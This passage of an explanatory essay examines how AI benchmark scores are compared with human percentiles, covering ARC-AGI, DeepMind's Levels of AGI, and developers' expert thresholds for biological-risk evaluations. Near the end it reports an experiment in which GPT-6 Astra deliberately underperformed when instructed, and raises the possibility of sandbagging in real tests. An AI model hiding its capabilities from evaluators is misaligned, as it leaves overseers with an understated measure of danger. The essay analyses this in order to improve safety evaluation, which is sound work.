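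The same gap remains in the latest results. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led on that harness with 81.2%. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers, but the adapter seems reasonable for comparisons with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move.

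A model that uses fewer actions than people may still solve the games differently. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that comparing action counts measures efficiency but doesn't show whether the model has learned the same concepts as people or revises its ideas appropriately when the evidence changes.

### The percentiles in "Levels of AGI"

Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework uses percentiles to define named levels of performance. It separates how well a system performs from the range of tasks it can do, so a system can rate high in one narrow field and low in general. According to The Decoder, the framework placed models like GPT-4 at the first of its five levels. DeepMind's later framework of ten cognitive abilities uses a broader population of educated adults.

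| Level | Threshold | People needed for a 95% chance of including someone above it |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled adult | Not a percentile |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | 5 |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | 29 |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | 299 |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | Everyone |

"Skilled" means having the skill the task requires. For writing in English, the comparison group would be adults who are literate and fluent in English, not all adults. This avoids giving a model credit for outscoring people who can't do the task at all. People can still disagree about who counts as skilled, for example on a puzzle game nobody has played before.

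The last column comes from the sampling formula used earlier for the 5th percentile. Supporting a claim at the 99th percentile takes 299 people unless one assumes a shape for the distribution, and few benchmark studies test that many people on the same items, let alone that many skilled ones. The *Watson & Holmes* study tested five players, which is just enough to support a claim at the 50th percentile.

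A model that beats the strongest humans tested might still be worse than someone outside the sample, so no sample can establish the top level of human performance. Chess is an exception because its players compete constantly and publicly, so the best ones are already known.

The forum post *What AI scores while we can still keep score* proposes replacing fixed levels with a measure of how rare it is for a person to match the model. It expresses rarity on the IQ scale, where about 1 person in 40 scores above 130 and about 1 in 750 scores above 145. Like the logarithmic scales of Romero and colleagues, this still distinguishes between models after they pass the 99th percentile. Mathematics suits the method because its competitions publish their score distributions. The scale ends at about 195, where the best of 8 billion people would be, because there is no one above that level to compare a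 model with.

### How quickly models cross the human range

In some fields, AI systems have taken a long time to cross the range of human ability, where percentile ranks are most informative. A chess program first beat a person in a tournament game in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion 30 years later.

Models have crossed the human range much faster on recent reasoning benchmarks. On the original ARC-AGI, Chollet and colleagues put the best AI scores at around 34% in early 2024, well below the average online worker. A preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 88% in late 2024, using an estimated $20,000 of computing per puzzle. By June 2026, a model had scored 98.5%, about the same as the two people who had attempted the whole private set. Models therefore went from well below the average worker to the level of the best individuals in roughly two years, although the human and AI scores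 come from different sets of puzzles.

Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-2, where the best model scored 3.0% in May 2025 and GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, models scored under 1% in March 2026. With the standard harness, the best scores rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 81.2% by early December. Small teams also made large gains. Faisal reports that the winning score in ARC Prize's annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

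These benchmarks aren't a fair sample of human abilities. Their designers aimed them at skills that models lacked, which attracted a lot of work on those skills. The best published scores on VisualPuzzles rose much more slowly and, without extra tools, were still slightly below the human median in late 2026.

The time a model takes to cross the human band also depends on how much people differ. A model gaining 1.5 points a month would need about 21 months to cross the VisualPuzzles band of 31.8 points, but only eight months to cross a band from 69 to 81, like the one for the narrow group in the earlier example. On a benchmark where nearly everyone does equally well, model scores can therefore go from below nearly all humans to above nearly all humans between one paper and the next.

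Before funding a large human study, researchers should consider that it may take months to run, and that the best models may have risen above the band by then. The results would still be useful for ranking smaller and cheaper models, which are often many months behind. In November 2026, for example, ARC Prize listed Inkling 2 Mini at 49.3% on ARC-AGI-2, close to the average person's score.

### Weak baselines and faulty items

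Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues argued in 2023 that "superhuman" scores on language benchmarks may reflect flaws in the benchmarks more than the models' abilities. Their reasons include small samples of items, low pay for the people tested and errors in the answer keys.

Newer baselines have some of the same problems. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that participants in the ARC-AGI-2 sessions could earn the most by quickly skipping hard puzzles. Their true ability may therefore be well above 53%.

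Models may also benefit from familiarity with a benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers' models had been trained, intentionally or not, on extensive data resembling the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 received grids as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, the colour code used in ARC puzzles.

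If a share *e* of the items have a wrong answer in the key, correcting them would shrink the model's lead by at most 2*e*. In the worst case, the model matched the wrong answer on all of these items while people gave the right one, so correcting the key would lower the model's score by *e* and raise the human score by *e*. With 5% faulty items, a lead of 8 points could disappear, but a lead of 30 points would still be at least 20.

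GPT-6.2 scored about 43 points above the estimated human average on ARC-AGI-2. Even if every faulty puzzle favoured the model as much as possible, more than a fifth of the puzzles would have to be faulty to explain the whole lead. Low effort by the people tested can't easily explain it either. If better incentives raised the human average from 53% to 75%, the model would still be about 21 points ahead. It is harder to rule out that the model did better because it had learned from far more examples of this kind of puzzle than any person sees, though that would not make its score false.

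A model that scores far above the average person may still not beat the best people. If some individuals can solve 97% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, as two did on the original benchmark, GPT-6.2 is roughly level with them. To find out whether anyone can, researchers would need to recruit unusually strong solvers, pay them well, and have them attempt the whole set. A better answer key or a larger sample of ordinary people would not settle the question.

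Unsolved problems provide another kind of evidence, because their human baseline is everyone who has tried to solve them. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Poorly paid test takers or a faulty answer key can't explain that result. But it is evidence of what a person and a model can do together, not of what the model can do alone. It is also a single problem, and like the puzzles that only models solved in CREATE, it doesn't show how the model would compare with the best mathematicians on other problems.

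## How do developers use human percentiles to judge dangerous capabilities?

Some AI developers test whether a model could help someone create a biological weapon, and they compare its scores with those of human experts to decide how much to restrict it. Using the median instead of the 95th percentile as the reference point can therefore change which safeguards a developer builds, not just how the result is reported.

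### A novice with an expert to ask

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for biology and chemistry. As OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains, a model is at the High level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is at the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention. (A system card is a report on a model's safety tests that a developer publishes with the model.)

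Both levels describe what people could do with the model, which a score such as 45% doesn't show. OpenAI hypothesizes that a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially in working out why an experiment failed, is one of the main obstacles for novices. It therefore tests whether models can troubleshoot experiments as well as scientists can. If a model can, a novice using it has something like an expert to consult.

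The comparison group has to be experts because, as with the bar exam, a high rank among all adults would mean little. Even then, "expert level" is too vague, because typical and top experts can have very different scores.

One argument for using the median expert as the reference point is that a novice would gain a lot from the help of any competent scientist. But written answers are only part of laboratory work, which is a reason to set the level higher. A novice might not know what to ask, or might misunderstand good advice, so a model may need to give better written answers than a typical expert before it makes much difference in practice, and how much better is a matter of judgement.

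Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a score below expert level as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. A score above expert level is much less conclusive, since a model can outscore experts on written questions and still be unable to guide a novice through an experiment. OpenAI therefore calls its levels "indicative thresholds" and considers outside testing and laboratory studies of how much AI helps people.

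### OpenAI's four tests

OpenAI uses four tests for the High level. One of them, ProtocolQA, has 108 short-answer questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. Its human scores come from 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Another, TroubleshootingBench, covers procedures that aren't available online. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used and created three questions about each, and 12 other experts with PhDs then took the test.

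The other two are a set of virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and 60 four-option questions on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up from colleagues or experience. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra did in September 2026.

| Test | Experts tested | OpenAI's threshold | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
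|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 31% (80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 19 | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | Not given | 80% (consensus) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

When refusals were counted as correct, Astra scored above three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High as a precaution. With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile on TroubleshootingBench depends mainly on the third-highest score, so 36.4% is a rough estimate. Astra's lead of at least 12 points makes this imprecision less of a concern.

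The consensus threshold is the score one person would get by giving the experts' most common answer to each question. Like the majority votes in the GLUE language benchmark, it reflects the performance of the group rather than of a typical member.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions, so a model's score depends on how refusals are counted. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra's two scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Its score is 63% if refusals count as wrong, 90% if they count as right, and 86% (38 of 44) if they are left out. To reach 80% on all 60 questions, Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right, which seems likely given how well it did on the rest, unless it refused mostly the hardest ones.

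OpenAI sets its thresholds for the Critical level partly by asking experts what score would be worrying, rather than by comparing models with human scores. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, for example, it chose a threshold of 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A perfect score is 1, and Astra scored 0.40.

### Verdicts that depend on the expert

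OpenAI gave more than one human level for two of these tests in its April 2025 card for the o3 and o4-mini models. On ProtocolQA, the median expert scored 42% and the consensus was 54%. On the tacit knowledge test, the 80th percentile was 63% and the consensus was 80%. OpenAI's earlier card for o1 listed a median of 57% for what appears to be the same test.

OpenAI concluded in 2025 that o3 was not at the High level, although it described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. No version of o3 reached either consensus score. However, a version with web browsing that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests scored above the median expert on ProtocolQA. The o3 models also scored above the 80th percentile on tacit knowledge and above the human average on virology.

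If OpenAI had used the median or average expert as its threshold, o3 would have passed all three tests that had a human comparison. That would have made the decision not to treat o3 as High harder to defend, although the decision also rested on other evidence.

For GPT-6 Astra, the choice of level changes how many of the four tests it passes:

| Human level | Tests passed, refusals counted as wrong | Tests passed, refusals counted as right |
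|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's actual thresholds | 2 | 3 |
| 80th percentile on every test | 3 | 3 |
| Median or average on every test | 3 | 4 |

(OpenAI gives no median for TroubleshootingBench, but the median can't be higher than the 80th percentile, which Astra passed.)

With refusals counted as wrong, Astra passes the 80th percentile on tacit knowledge by 0.3 points and falls short of the median on ProtocolQA by 0.6 points, less than one question in each case. A safety decision shouldn't depend on differences that small, and this one didn't, since OpenAI treated the model as High anyway.

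Another problem with the ProtocolQA threshold is that OpenAI changed how it describes the number. In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI still called 54% the "consensus expert baseline". In its July card for GPT-5.6, it called 54% the 80th-percentile expert score. The descriptions of the test don't explain the change.

Both labels could be correct if the consensus score and the 80th-percentile score happen to be equal. But on the tacit knowledge test, the consensus was 17 points higher than the 80th percentile. If 54% is the consensus on ProtocolQA, the 80th-percentile expert may have scored less, perhaps less than the 45.4% that Astra gets when refusals are counted as right. ProtocolQA is the only test that Astra didn't pass, and it could then count as a pass under OpenAI's own stated standard. Publishing the 19 individual scores, without names, would show what the 80th-percentile score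 was.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The virology questions come from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which OpenAI and other developers use. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. Test takers get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones.

This scoring makes lucky guesses rare. Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. It also makes competent people look worse than they are. An expert who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get only 26% of six-statement questions right (0.8⁶).

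The 36 virologists in the human study averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. Matching makes the baseline more demanding because it doesn't penalise people for gaps in their knowledge of unrelated parts of virology. Models have to answer questions from every specialty. The 78th percentile score among the experts was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as an estimate of the 80th percentile.

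In SecureBio's tests, which Reed and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, both above the 78th percentile among experts. By mid-2026, no expert outscored the best models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model a score of about 54% and ranks it above every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2, 2026) gives the most recent result, about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its chart shows Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at a similar level and an expert baseline of 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated version that is harder to solve through shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its lead. Both scores leave out refused questions and come from a variant of the model without the filters that would normally block dangerous requests,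 so they measure what the model knows, not how much help an ordinary user could get from it.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra would both rank above all 36 experts, so we can learn little more from percentile ranks. If the 36 were a random sample of virologists, beating all of them would support a rank above about the 92nd percentile with 95% confidence (0.92³⁶ is about 5%), which is not enough to show that the models outperform nearly all virologists.

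The question format also affects the comparison. In 2025, OpenAI used an early version of the test that required a single answer. The average human score was 40%, and every model OpenAI listed scored higher, including the older GPT-4o. According to Reed and colleagues, o1 and o3 both scored 59% in this format, but o3 led by 9 points in SecureBio's stricter format. The easier format had hidden most or all of the improvement.

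Different versions also have different baselines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 questions that don't need an image and gives an expert score of 21.1%. OpenAI called 22.1% the median in its GPT-5.5 card and the mean in later cards. These inconsistencies would have mattered when models were scoring in the twenties, but they don't affect any conclusions now that models score near 60%.

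### What developers should report

Readers can check a threshold only if the developer explains where it came from. The 2025 reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, is a checklist for that explanation. Under the standard, a developer should report how many people provided the human scores, what qualifications they had and how it recruited them. The developer should also describe the conditions of the human test and any differences from the model's test.

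The standard requires developers to justify a human figure that is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model. This rule applies to OpenAI's 80th percentile, since a model's score is its average accuracy. In the biology section of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives no reason for choosing the 80th percentile over the median or the 95th.

The STREAM standard also asks developers to state in advance which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Developers can withhold details that would help someone misuse a model, as long as an independent body sees those details and publicly confirms that it has. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could describe a bad test thoroughly and still meet every criterion.

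Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who also helped write the standard, used it to review OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. The reports predate the standard, so the review shows what developers already reported, not whether they followed it. For most tests, two of the researchers rated the report separately and then settled disagreements as a group. They also sent the ratings to the companies for comment.

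None of the reports did consistently well. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA results, but only 8 of 22 for another biology test. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in at least one report, including eight that were fully met, so developers could improve their reports a lot by copying one another.

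Unlike the other two, Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology scores, but it compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three and possibly level with them on the other three. Google's original chart showed that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

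Reed and colleagues point out that even the corrected chart compares scores from two different formats of the virology test. Gemini chose a single answer, while the experts took a harder version that required them to select every true statement. Some of Gemini's lead on that test therefore comes from the easier format.

No report included an example question or stated concretely what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. The second omission is more serious for thresholds, because a developer that hasn't committed to a threshold can move it after seeing the scores. Between April and July 2026, OpenAI lowered its threshold on a protein-binding test from 50% to 30% and raised its threshold on a DNA-design test from 80% to 90%. Neither change affected a verdict, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% on the first test and 13.7% on the second, below both the old and new thresholds.

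OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a life-sciences model, still lists ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, although OpenAI had been considering retiring TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, again has separate tests for the High and Critical levels. SecureBio, an outside tester, instead compares the same GPT-6.2 Astra model with the median expert, so it and OpenAI can describe one model's results against two different human levels.

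### Warning too early or too late

ProtocolQA results show how much time can pass between models reaching a low threshold and a high one. A version of o3 passed the lower threshold, the median expert's score, in April 2025. Seventeen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra still hadn't reached the higher threshold of 54%, even with its refusals counted as correct. A developer relying on this test alone would have flagged the risk in 2025 if it used the lower threshold, but would not yet have done so if it used the higher one.

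The low threshold leaves developers time to build safeguards, which is especially important for models with downloadable weights because they can't be taken back after release. But so many models can cross a low threshold that it stops being informative. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all beat the average human on the single-answer virology test, so beating that average couldn't help anyone decide which of them needed more protection. Unnecessary restrictions also block legitimate researchers from getting help with vaccines or diagnostics.

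How low the threshold should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that failing to restrict a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it is the better choice when

50 × *p* > 1 − *p*

which is true when *p* is above about 2%. A developer with these values shouldn't wait until a model is probably dangerous. It should act while danger is still unlikely, and that favours the median expert over the 80th percentile or the consensus. The ratio of 50 is invented, and someone who thought the two mistakes were equally bad would wait until *p* reached 50%.

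A high threshold is also riskier when the test may understate what a model can do. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompts or further training could raise them. A model could also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell 15.9 points, from 84.8% to 68.9%. The same drop on TroubleshootingBench would have lowered its score from 48.4% (counting refusals as wrong) to about 32.5%, below the 36.4% threshold.

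That experiment shows that the model can underperform when asked, but not that it did so in the real tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raises the possibility of underperformance when discussing the newer model, whose scores on the High-level biology tests were slightly lower than before. The drop could just as easily be noise or a side effect of training. Such errors are more likely to change the result when the threshold is far above the typical expert than when it is low enough for the model to pass even with a reduced score.

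The best compromise is probably to use two thresholds. Passing the median expert could trigger slower and more expensive tests, such as studies in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. Strong safeguards could follow if those studies showed a real benefit, or if the model passed the 80th percentile before the studies were finished. The second condition is needed because laboratory studies take time, and a developer shouldn't be able to avoid acting by leaving them unfinished.
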